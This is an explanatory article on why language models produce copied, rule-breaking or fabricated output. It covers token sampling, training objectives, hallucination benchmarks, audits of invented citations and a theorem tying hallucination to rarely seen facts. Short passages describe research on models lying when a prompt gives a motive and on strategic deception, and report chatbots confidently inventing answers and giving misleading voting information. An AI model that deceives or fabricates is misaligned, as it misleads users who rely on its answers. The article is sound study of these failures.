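# Why language models produce derivative, rule-breaking or fabricated outputs

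## How does a language model write, and what are the three kinds of failure?

A large language model is a neural network that writes by predicting what is likely to come next, one small piece of text at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way, with further training to make them useful as assistants. Most of their output is fluent, and much of it is correct. They also fail in three ways: they copy existing text or fall back on stock material, they break rules the user has spelled out, and they present invented things as fact. A popular explanation for all three is that the models imitate text without understanding it, and that the failures are imitation gone wrong. Whether this explanation holds depends on how the models generate text and what their training rewards.

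### Choosing the next token

Models read and write in tokens, units that are each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, a model computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, work through the phrase "So long and thanks for", the start of a Douglas Adams title, with the vocabulary cut down to four candidates. The network first gives each candidate a raw score, or logit: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

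pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of candidate i, the sum runs over all candidates, and T is a setting called temperature. With T at 1, the four exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61. Dividing each by their total of 7.5 gives 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

A separate routine, the decoder, then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the draw as looking up a random number on a line from 0 to 1. In the textbook's example, "all" would occupy the stretch from 0 to 0.44, "the" the stretch from 0.44 to 0.77, and so on. A random number of 0.60 would therefore pick "the", even though "all" was more likely. The decoder appends the chosen token to the text, and the network computes new probabilities for the longer text. If the draw had picked "all", the network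 would have given "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17 for the next token. The process repeats until the decoder picks a special token that ends the response.

This procedure does not confine a model to sentences from its training text. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different twenty-token continuations, though nearly all of them are gibberish.

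Temperature stretches or shrinks the gaps between the scores before softmax does its work. For the same four tokens, Jurafsky and Martin give these probabilities:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Always choosing the most probable token, which is roughly what happens at very low temperatures, produces generic and often repetitive text. When the decoder samples from the unadjusted probabilities, each odd token is improbable, but there are so many that it picks one often enough to produce weird sentences. An odd token can do more harm when a program acts on the model's output. In Hydari and Iqbal's example of a customer-support system, the token for denying a request has a probability of 0.1% at temperature 0.5, 1.9% at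 1 and 7.9% at 2.

Changing the temperature does not change how the candidate tokens rank, however. If the most likely continuation is false, a low temperature only makes the model produce that falsehood more reliably.

### What pretraining rewards

The scores depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. Developers first set the weights in pretraining, during which the model works through an enormous body of text, largely from the web, and predicts each token from the ones before it. A training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss. Averaged over N tokens it is

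L = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. If the text in the example continues with "all", which had a probability of 0.44, the penalty is 0.82 (in natural logarithms). If it continues with "that", at 0.08, the penalty is 2.53. The program then shifts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens to produce a base model.

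The penalty falls only when the model puts more probability on the token that the text contains. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false, and the formula has no term for whether a phrase is original or a reply is permitted. A wrong date on a web page counts as much as a right one. A model that gave every token of a copyrighted chapter a probability of 1 would have a perfect score on that chapter. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes next-word prediction as optimising plausibility, not correctness.

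Pretraining rewards truth indirectly, where true text is plentiful and regular. To predict what follows "The square root of 4 is", or who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, a model has to favour the correct answer, because nearly all such text contains it. Jurafsky and Martin credit this process with the large amount of knowledge that models show in use. But Kalai and colleagues argue that models make errors where facts lack repeated support in the training text, even if every sentence in it is true.

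### Post-training and the prompt

A base model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two failures from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", it continued with "The small dog crossed the road." Both are reasonable predictions of what might come next on a web page, but neither answers the request.

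Developers deal with this in post-training. They first train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each paired with a suitable response, such as a Spanish sentence and its English translation. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, but it covers only the response.

Examples show a model what to write but not what to avoid, so preference training adds that information. People, or another model, compare two responses to a prompt and mark one as better. Training then makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The chosen response need not be true. In a pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The rejected answer is just "Yes", and the preferred one includes the false statement that Americans call all processed, bottled foods smoothies. In another pair, the rejected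 response to "What is malaria?" is an admission of ignorance. Jurafsky and Martin concede that many preferred answers are not very good, though the training seems to help as long as they are better than the rejected ones.

The last kind of post-training uses tasks that a program can score, typically mathematics problems with a known answer. The tasks can also be writing prompts with formal requirements. One sample prompt asks for an essay on aluminium cans that includes the words "waste", "material" and "meal" and runs to more than 30 sentences. The program rewards the model for following these rules but does not check whether what the essay says about cans is correct.

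A model stores what it learns in these stages in its weights, which ordinary use does not change. Its stored knowledge therefore stops at a fixed cutoff date, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains for life scientists. The prompt is a second source of information. It consists of the user's question, any documents the user pastes in and the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), all joined into one long sequence of tokens. These tokens change the network's internal activity while it computes the next token, but they do not change the weights, so whatever the model picked up from them is lost when the conversation ends.

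A rule in the prompt is therefore more text for the model to condition on. An instruction not to use the word "Paris" can lower the probability of "Paris", perhaps almost to zero, but the basic loop has no step that removes the word from the options.

### Derivative, rule-breaking and fabricated output

Derivative output is text that is copied or generic where the task calls for something new. The clearest evidence of copying comes from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), a study of 14 models whose weights anyone can download and 200 books from a pirated collection. The study recovered a near-perfect copy of *Harry Potter* from one of the models, Llama 3.1 70B. It also stresses that models do not memorise all of their training data, and that the amount varies by model and by book. Generic output is less precisely defined. If a model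 answered a hundred separate requests for an original story with much the same story, its output would be derivative in this sense, even if no sentence matched any source.

Rule-breaking output violates an explicit constraint, such as a word limit or a ban on a word. If a prompt asks for the capital of France without the word "Paris" and the model answers "Paris", the answer is correct but breaks the rule. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that the higher the probability the model gave a word before it was forbidden, the more often the model used it anyway.

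Fabricated output is plausible but false or unsupported text presented as fact. Most of the literature calls this "hallucination". Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" and got "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, and none of the chatbots answered "I don't know".

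Researchers call a fabrication intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the real world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the intrinsic kind with a summary that says the US Food and Drug Administration rejected an Ebola vaccine, when the original article says the agency approved it. Its extrinsic example is the sentence "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885", about an animal that never existed. A reader can catch an intrinsic error by checking the answer against the prompt, but needs an outside source to catch an extrinsic one.

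Researchers still disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include anything factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. *HalluLens* (2025) more narrowly defines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data, so an answer that was correct when training ended but is now out of date is a factual error, not a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the choice of definition determines what a test counts.

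A single answer can also belong to more than one category. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Each answer was fabricated and also broke the instruction.

None of the three failures requires an intention to deceive. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) adopts an established definition of lying as saying something you believe is false in order to make the listener accept it. It therefore measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the facts. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its experiments, counting a false answer to a plain question as a hallucination, and a false answer as a lie when the prompt has supplied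 a motive, such as the role of a salesperson who must sell no matter what. Attributing beliefs to a model is contestable, but a model that gives three different birthdays in three attempts is unlikely to be concealing a settled belief.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses "deception" broadly enough to include false output with no goal behind it, and reserves "strategic deception" for the goal-directed kind. Limiting "deception" to the goal-directed kind is more helpful for tracing causes, because a model that hides a correct answer needs a different explanation from one that has no correct answer to give.

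### One cause or several

A critic of the technology, interviewed in Communications of the ACM, argues that it is useless to tell a language model not to lie, hallucinate or use copyrighted material, because these systems learned from copyrighted material and will not be able to judge. The critic says a rule against discrimination fails too, because models trained on real-world data tend to repeat past stereotypes instead of following abstract principles.

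The pretraining objective gives this view some support, since it contains no term for truth, originality or permission. But the same objective and token-by-token loop are also behind every correct, original and rule-following answer, so they cannot by themselves explain why a particular answer fails. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few tokens (D/EEP/SEE/K, in their illustration) rather than as eight characters. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct count of one. R1 also generates one token at a time, so next-token prediction alone was not enough to cause V3's error.

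There is also a tradeoff between copying and fabrication. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which only reproduced passages from an error-free body of text would never state a falsehood. Such a model would also be as derivative as possible. Any model that goes beyond its sources can be original but can also be wrong. It is therefore an open question how far one cause explains all three failures.

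## How often do current models fabricate, and how is that measured?

Language models have no single fabrication rate, because the measured rate depends on how hard the questions are and whether the tester divides the wrong answers by all answers or only some of them. The same model can therefore look reliable or unreliable.

### Questions answered from memory

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures a model's knowledge separately from how often it guesses. The original version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 questions from authoritative academic and industry sources, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. In October 2026 the firm released version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy to distinguish one model from another.

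Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives three numbers for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The other two are

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + declined)

net score = correct − wrong

with the net score in percentage points. The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out altogether. It covers only the questions the model failed to get right, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to them when it could have admitted ignorance.

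Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between the two is the share of questions it answered wrongly, 12%. It failed to give a correct answer to 21% of questions, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, is about 12/21, or 57%. Because both published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

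Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it must answer fewer of these questions correctly than Fable 5.2. The three best net scores all come from settings of Fable 5.2, and the lowest of them is 64. Carbon's net score is a − 0.04(1 − a), where a is its accuracy. That score can be at most 0.64, so a is at most about 65%. However, Carbon gives wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, a third of Fable's share.

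The most accurate model need not fabricate least because accuracy depends on what a model has stored, while the hallucination rate depends on what it does when it has stored nothing useful. A few hypothetical models make the difference clearer:

| Results per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
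| Hypothetical cautious model | 50 | 2 | 48 | 4% | 48 |
| Hypothetical bolder model | 50 | 12 | 38 | 24% | 38 |
| Hypothetical model that always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

Suppose the bolder model learned 29 of the facts it had declined to give. Its results would then match those of Fable 5.2, and its hallucination rate would have risen from 24% to 57% without one additional wrong answer. The rate also compares models on different questions, since the ones a strong model misses are probably harder than most of those a weak model misses. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by today's standards, has the third-lowest rate on the benchmark, at 8%, but a low rate is little use to a user if the model rarely gives an answer.

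The split between knowledge and caution already existed when the benchmark first appeared. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at under 30%. All but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net score was slightly above zero. A net score of 67 a year later, on harder questions, is a large improvement.

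A tenth of the original questions are public, so developers could train a model on them. At the launch of version 1.1, however, 86 models' scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points. The bigger limitation is that the questions are deliberately difficult, so a 12% error rate does not mean that 12% of everyday answers are wrong.

### Answers from documents and web searches

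Many people ask a model to work from a text they supply, and the model fabricates if it adds something the text does not support. The AI company Vectara runs a leaderboard that tests for this with a private collection of articles. Each model receives an article and a standard instruction to summarise it. A second model, trained to detect hallucinations, scores the summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Tamber et al. (2025), who describe the leaderboard, report that models still frequently contradict the supplied documents or add unsupported information.

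Using one model to grade another is cheap, but the result then depends on the grader. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that such graders have failures of their own and need checking against human judgement. A test of legal work, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, uses a panel of three judges and a stricter rule. Each finished document is compared with the source files for the task, and the model gets no credit if the document contains even one material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

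*HalluHard* (2026) tests models in conversations with several turns, which is closer to how people use a chatbot for research. In a long conversation, an early mistake can carry over into later answers, which a test of single questions cannot detect. The benchmark has 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and coding. Its grader follows the citations in each answer and reads the sources in full, including PDFs. Web search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, from about 60% of cases to just over 30%. GPT-5.2, with search and extended reasoning, also hallucinated in around 30% of cases. Newer models have replaced both, so these are not current rates.

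Rankings differ between these benchmarks because the tasks call for different abilities. A model that knows little can still summarise an article faithfully, since the article contains all the facts it needs. A knowledgeable model may add a true fact that the article omits. Knowing that fact would help its score on AA-Omniscience, but a test of faithfulness can count the addition as unsupported. Declining to answer protects a model's score on AA-Omniscience but doesn't help when the task is to write a summary. With web search, a model also has to find a relevant source, read it correctly and attach it to the right claim. It can fail at any of these steps even if it recalls facts very well.

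### Invented citations in published papers

Researchers can count fabrications outside the laboratory by checking scientific references, because a cited work either exists or does not. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. These came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed journal articles.

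The researchers first looked up every title in an index built from two large databases of scholarly work, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works and helped repair titles that the software had misread. This left 1.54% unmatched, which the researchers searched for on Google Scholar.

A title that still has no match may belong to an obscure work or contain a formatting error, and such titles appeared long before ChatGPT. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as a baseline and attributed only the excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. That came to roughly 12,700 invented citations in one month. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932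 for all of 2025, assuming the trends continued to December.

The six-digit total is less precise than it looks, because it includes a forecast for the last months of the year, and nearly two thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, where the audit covered only the sample. The method also cannot be used to identify which individual references are invented. Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound, because they checked only whether the title existed. A real paper cited for something it does not say would pass, and they believe this error is more common. An invented title can also pass if several papers have already copied it, since the Google Scholar step accepts works that multiple papers cite.

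The evidence that language models caused the rise in missing references is good but indirect. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, and papers whose wording shows more signs of AI assistance have more missing references.

A second audit also found a rise in fabricated references, but in far fewer papers, so the rise is much better established than its size. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a letter to The Lancet by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, who examined nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found a non-existent reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the share of papers with at least one such reference rose by at least 2 percentage points (one paper in 50) in every collection. Part of the gap may come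 from what each team could check. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the Lancet team verified references that had a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers, and an invented reference may have neither.

Audits can also greatly overstate fabrication. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. A re-examination found that most of these were errors by the audit's own software, which had misread identifiers in PDF files. A check of the original bibliographies found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Zhao and colleagues' baseline partly protects against this mistake, because software errors that are equally common in old and new papers don't add to the excess over the baseline.

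These rates are also much lower than the rate at which models invent references when asked for them. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they invented between 14% and 95% of the citations they produced. They tended to cite well-known titles correctly and made more errors with obscure and recent works. Published papers contain fewer invented references because people supply most of the references and catch some of the invented ones. The audits therefore measure how often a model invents a reference and the author fails to catch it.

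Moderators and editors miss most of the fabricated citations in the papers they receive. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations get past arXiv's moderators. When they traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the non-existent citations were still there. Most affected papers contain only a few fabricated citations among many real ones, which makes the fabricated ones easy to miss.

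### Court filings and voting questions

Fabrications also appear in court filings. Zhao and colleagues cite, among other recent cases, a New York Times report from April 2026 in which a top law firm said that AI "hallucinations" had created errors in a court filing. They also cite the Thomson Reuters Institute, which called such inventions "still pervasive" in legal filings. These reports show that the problem persists in a profession with strong reasons to check its sources, but they do not give a rate, which would require also counting the filings without fabrications. Zhao and colleagues expect fabrication to be more common in law than in science, because science has better tools for verification. That is a guess, and readers can check legal citations too, by looking up the decisions.

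Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of the voting information given by seven chatbots and AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

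McQue (2026) covered the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises that story and the companies' replies. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit said its comparison with the web version gave similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

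A model that remembers facts well can still get voting questions wrong, because the rules change and it will repeat last year's deadline if it does not look up the new one. This may be why Claude did worst here even though a Claude model leads AA-Omniscience. The 13.9% includes outdated answers as well as fabrications, and *HalluLens* would not count the outdated ones as hallucinations. Either kind of error can make a voter miss a deadline. Declining to answer also leaves voters without the information they need. In Spanish, 32% of the voting questions ended in a refusal, an error message or no answer, against 14% for the same questions in English.

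### What counts as a hallucination

Some researchers think that the benchmarks mix up different kinds of error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve "hallucination" for a wrong answer that the model gives with no sign of doubt. They reword the question, vary the instructions and change the sampling settings, without adding any hints. If the right answer ever appears, they call the original error a "semantic illusion", meaning that the model had the knowledge but failed to use it. The name comes from a trick question for humans. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often say two, although they know that the ark was Noah's.

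Kim and colleagues call an error a "confabulation" if every version of the question produces a confident wrong answer, and conclude that the model probably lacks the knowledge or can't access it. DeepSeek-V3's three invented birthdays for Adam Kalai would be a confabulation if no rewording produced the right date or an admission of ignorance. If the model never gives the right answer but expresses doubt at least once, they classify the case separately as expressed uncertainty.

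They applied this scheme to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using factual questions from the TriviaQA and SimpleQA datasets. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. After they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was unsure, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions barely changed.

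Much of what looks like confident invention may therefore depend on whether the prompt allows the model to express doubt. But a question no longer counts as confabulation if the model admits uncertainty under even one wording, so the models would not necessarily have admitted their ignorance in ordinary use. More rewordings can also turn up a correct answer that the first few missed, so the confabulation figure is an upper limit on missing knowledge. The proportions may be quite different in large current models.

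The same confusion affects software for detecting hallucinations. Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty. With the answer-only instructions, the detectors gave their highest average hallucination score, 0.61, to answers that expressed uncertainty, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. A detector can therefore do well by flagging answers that already include a warning to the reader. Of 24 researchers who had published on hallucination, 23 told Kim and colleagues that the field should separate it from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

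This criticism applies only partly to AA-Omniscience, because it does not count a refusal as a wrong answer. But its three numbers do not show whether Fable 5.2 never learned a fact or would have recalled it if the question had been worded differently.

None of these measures shows whether a reader can spot the error. Müller and colleagues studied the user's side by having 193 people complete a ten-item questionnaire after trying to provoke hallucinations. On a scale from −1 to +1, the participants rated the models higher for factual accuracy (0.34) than for how easily they could verify the sources (0.18) or for presenting information without misleading them (0.09). Nobody checked whether the answers were true, so the scores measure trust rather than reliability.

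## Why does a model trained on true text make false statements?

A model can repeat a falsehood from its training text, but the three different wrong birthdays that a model gave for Adam Kalai are unlikely to have come from there. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead to such inventions even if every sentence in the training text were true. Telling true statements from false ones is easier than writing true ones, and they prove that a model that does badly at the easier task must also write falsehoods, as long as its probabilities roughly match the training text.

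### From writing statements to judging them

The proof starts with a finite set of plausible statements, such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1". Some are valid (the set V) and the rest are errors (the set E). The training text contains only valid statements, and each statement x makes up a share p(x) of it. The trained model writes x with probability p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the statements in E.

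The same probabilities can also serve to judge statements. Imagine a test in which half of the items come from the training distribution, and so are valid, while the other half are random picks from E. The model "accepts" a statement if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. The share of test items it misjudges is err_iiv, short for "is it valid". The result is

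err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small for many facts, since a person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is a measure of calibration. If A is the set of statements the model accepts, then

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

which is the gap between how often the model writes the statements it accepts and how often they occur in the training text.

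Kalai and colleagues give a short proof in the version published in Nature. If the model accepts a false statement, it writes that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, but the statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Now suppose the model rejects some true statements, which together make up a share q of the training text and q/2 of the test. The model must write statements below the threshold with a probability of at least q − δ. True statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The model therefore writes false statements with a probability of at least q − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

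A single unknown birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has no information about the date and gives each of the 365 possibilities a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It therefore misclassifies every true item in the test but no false ones, which makes err_iiv 0.5. Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.73%.

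Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the bound against two models that never make errors in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes from an MIT lecture. A model that always answers "I don't know" rejects nearly every true statement, but its δ is close to 1, which cancels the rest of the bound. A model that picks at random from all the valid statements has a δ of zero, but it judges every statement correctly. A model can therefore avoid errors by being badly calibrated or by separating truth from falsehood very well.

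### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Bad calibration is not an easy way out during pretraining, because the cross-entropy loss penalises it. Suppose the statements in A make up 50% of the training text but the model writes them 60% of the time. Multiply the probability of each of them by 1 + α, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. If the loss was L before the change, it is now

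ℓ(α) = L + log(1 + α·p̂(A)) − p(A)·log(1 + α)

At α = 0, the slope of this function is p̂(A) − p(A), which equals δ up to sign. In the example the slope is 0.10, so making these statements slightly less probable would lower the loss. Training repeats such adjustments until the slope is close to zero. This assumes that the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training gets near a minimum of the loss.

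Some direct evidence for this comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. But multiple choice is an easy case because there are only four possible answers. The theory requires calibration over whole facts, and a model can word the same fact in a huge number of ways. Kalai and Vempala (2024), who present an earlier version of the theory in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, concede that measuring this kind of calibration may be intractable outside synthetic settings.

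The proof covers any method that fits probabilities to a body of text, whether or not the method produces one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues remark that human speakers also produce one word at a time. The tendency towards error comes from matching the distribution of the text with limited data.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound is useful only if err_iiv can be estimated. For arbitrary facts, which can't be deduced from other facts, counting how often they appear in the training text is enough to estimate it.

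The method goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a training set contains N birthday statements and one is removed at random. Its person will be missing from the rest exactly when that person's birthday appeared only once in the full set. The chance of removing such a statement, called a singleton, is the number of singletons divided by N. This is the singleton rate, sr. Since the removed statement was a draw from the same source as any new one, sr also estimates the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. If 2 million of 10 million statements are singletons, about 20% of further statements from that source will be about people whose birthdays are not in the training set.

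Kalai and colleagues connect this to err_iiv by noting that the trained model cannot depend on a birthday that was missing from its data, so the birthday can be treated as if it were chosen at random after training. On average, the model will then misjudge half of the test items about that person, whichever items it accepts or rejects. Missing facts therefore add half their share to err_iiv. The main bound doubles err_iiv, so they add their full share to the bound, and the singleton rate estimates that share.

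The full theorem includes corrections for chance. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. The 2 is there because each question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". For a singleton rate of 20%, the bound works out as follows:

| Birthday statements (N) | Correction for chance | Lowest possible error rate, before subtracting δ |
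|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 241.7 points | −222.3% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 10 million | 4.2 points | 15.3% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 18.9% |

With 10 million statements, a model with a δ of zero must make errors at least 15.3% of the time. With 1,000 statements, the theorem's lower bound is −222%, which gives no information because every error rate is above it. This happens because the constants in the proof are too large for a small training set, not because a small training set is safer. Kalai and colleagues' informal version, that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% hallucination, leaves out these corrections.

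The errors the theorem predicts need not be about the singletons themselves. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated model that remembers every birthday in its data, including those it saw once. For everyone else, it says "I don't know" as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a random date. With 10 million statements, its error rate is at most 20.4%, so the theorem's lower bound could not be much higher. Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text would not eliminate false statements, because a calibrated model learns how often to abstain but still guesses the rest of the time.

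The theory fits some familiar cases. Nearly every country's capital appears many times in the training text, and models rarely get capitals wrong. But a person's birthday or date of death may appear only in one obituary. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of such facts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it writes.

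Invented citations are among the best-known fabrications, but the singleton theorem explains them less well. Scholars list their papers on web pages and CVs, and indexes and other papers repeat the titles, so few titles should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the network stores titles less reliably than a database compiled from the same training text would. *GhostCite* found that models make more errors with obscure and recent works, which suggests that rarity still matters, but the theorem alone does not explain errors about papers that appear several times.

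### When the facts are in the training text

A model can also misjudge statements because it represents the task badly. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the two before it. Suppose a trigram model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". It predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it must give both openings the same probabilities. If the two openings are equally common, at least half of its endings will be wrong. More training text would not help, because its prediction still would not depend on "She" or "He".

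Modern models have similar trouble counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and so did Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave answers as high as 7. A model receives text as tokens rather than letters, so it needs to have learned how each token is spelled and then combine that information correctly. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out first and counted correctly, which Kalai and colleagues take as evidence that V3's problem was the way it handled the task.

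A better model can avoid spelling errors because spelling follows rules that a model can learn, but no model can work out a birthday that its training text neither contains nor implies. Kalai and Vempala note that many people would not call mistakes about systematic facts such as spelling hallucinations.

Unfamiliar prompts cause further errors. The theorem assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training text, which is unrealistic. Kalai and colleagues suggest that asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may mislead some models because the question is rare in the training text. A prompt can also presuppose something false, as in Kalai and Vempala's example "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which no true list of names can complete.

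The training text also contains falsehoods, and base models reproduce some of them, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The main bound assumes that all the text is true, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher, though they do not calculate by how much. They report that post-training reduces some of these copied errors.

### Testing the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in small models whose training data they could control. They used true facts from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They trained bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before, on 10,000 entries at a time, varying how often facts were repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated entries that were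 false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

The slope is half of what the singleton rate alone would suggest. The bound allows for this because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. A bigram model also represents films poorly. It predicts the genre from the director without using the title, so it can easily combine parts of different films. Miao and Kearns found that models that used more of the preceding context hallucinated less, although the general relationship remained.

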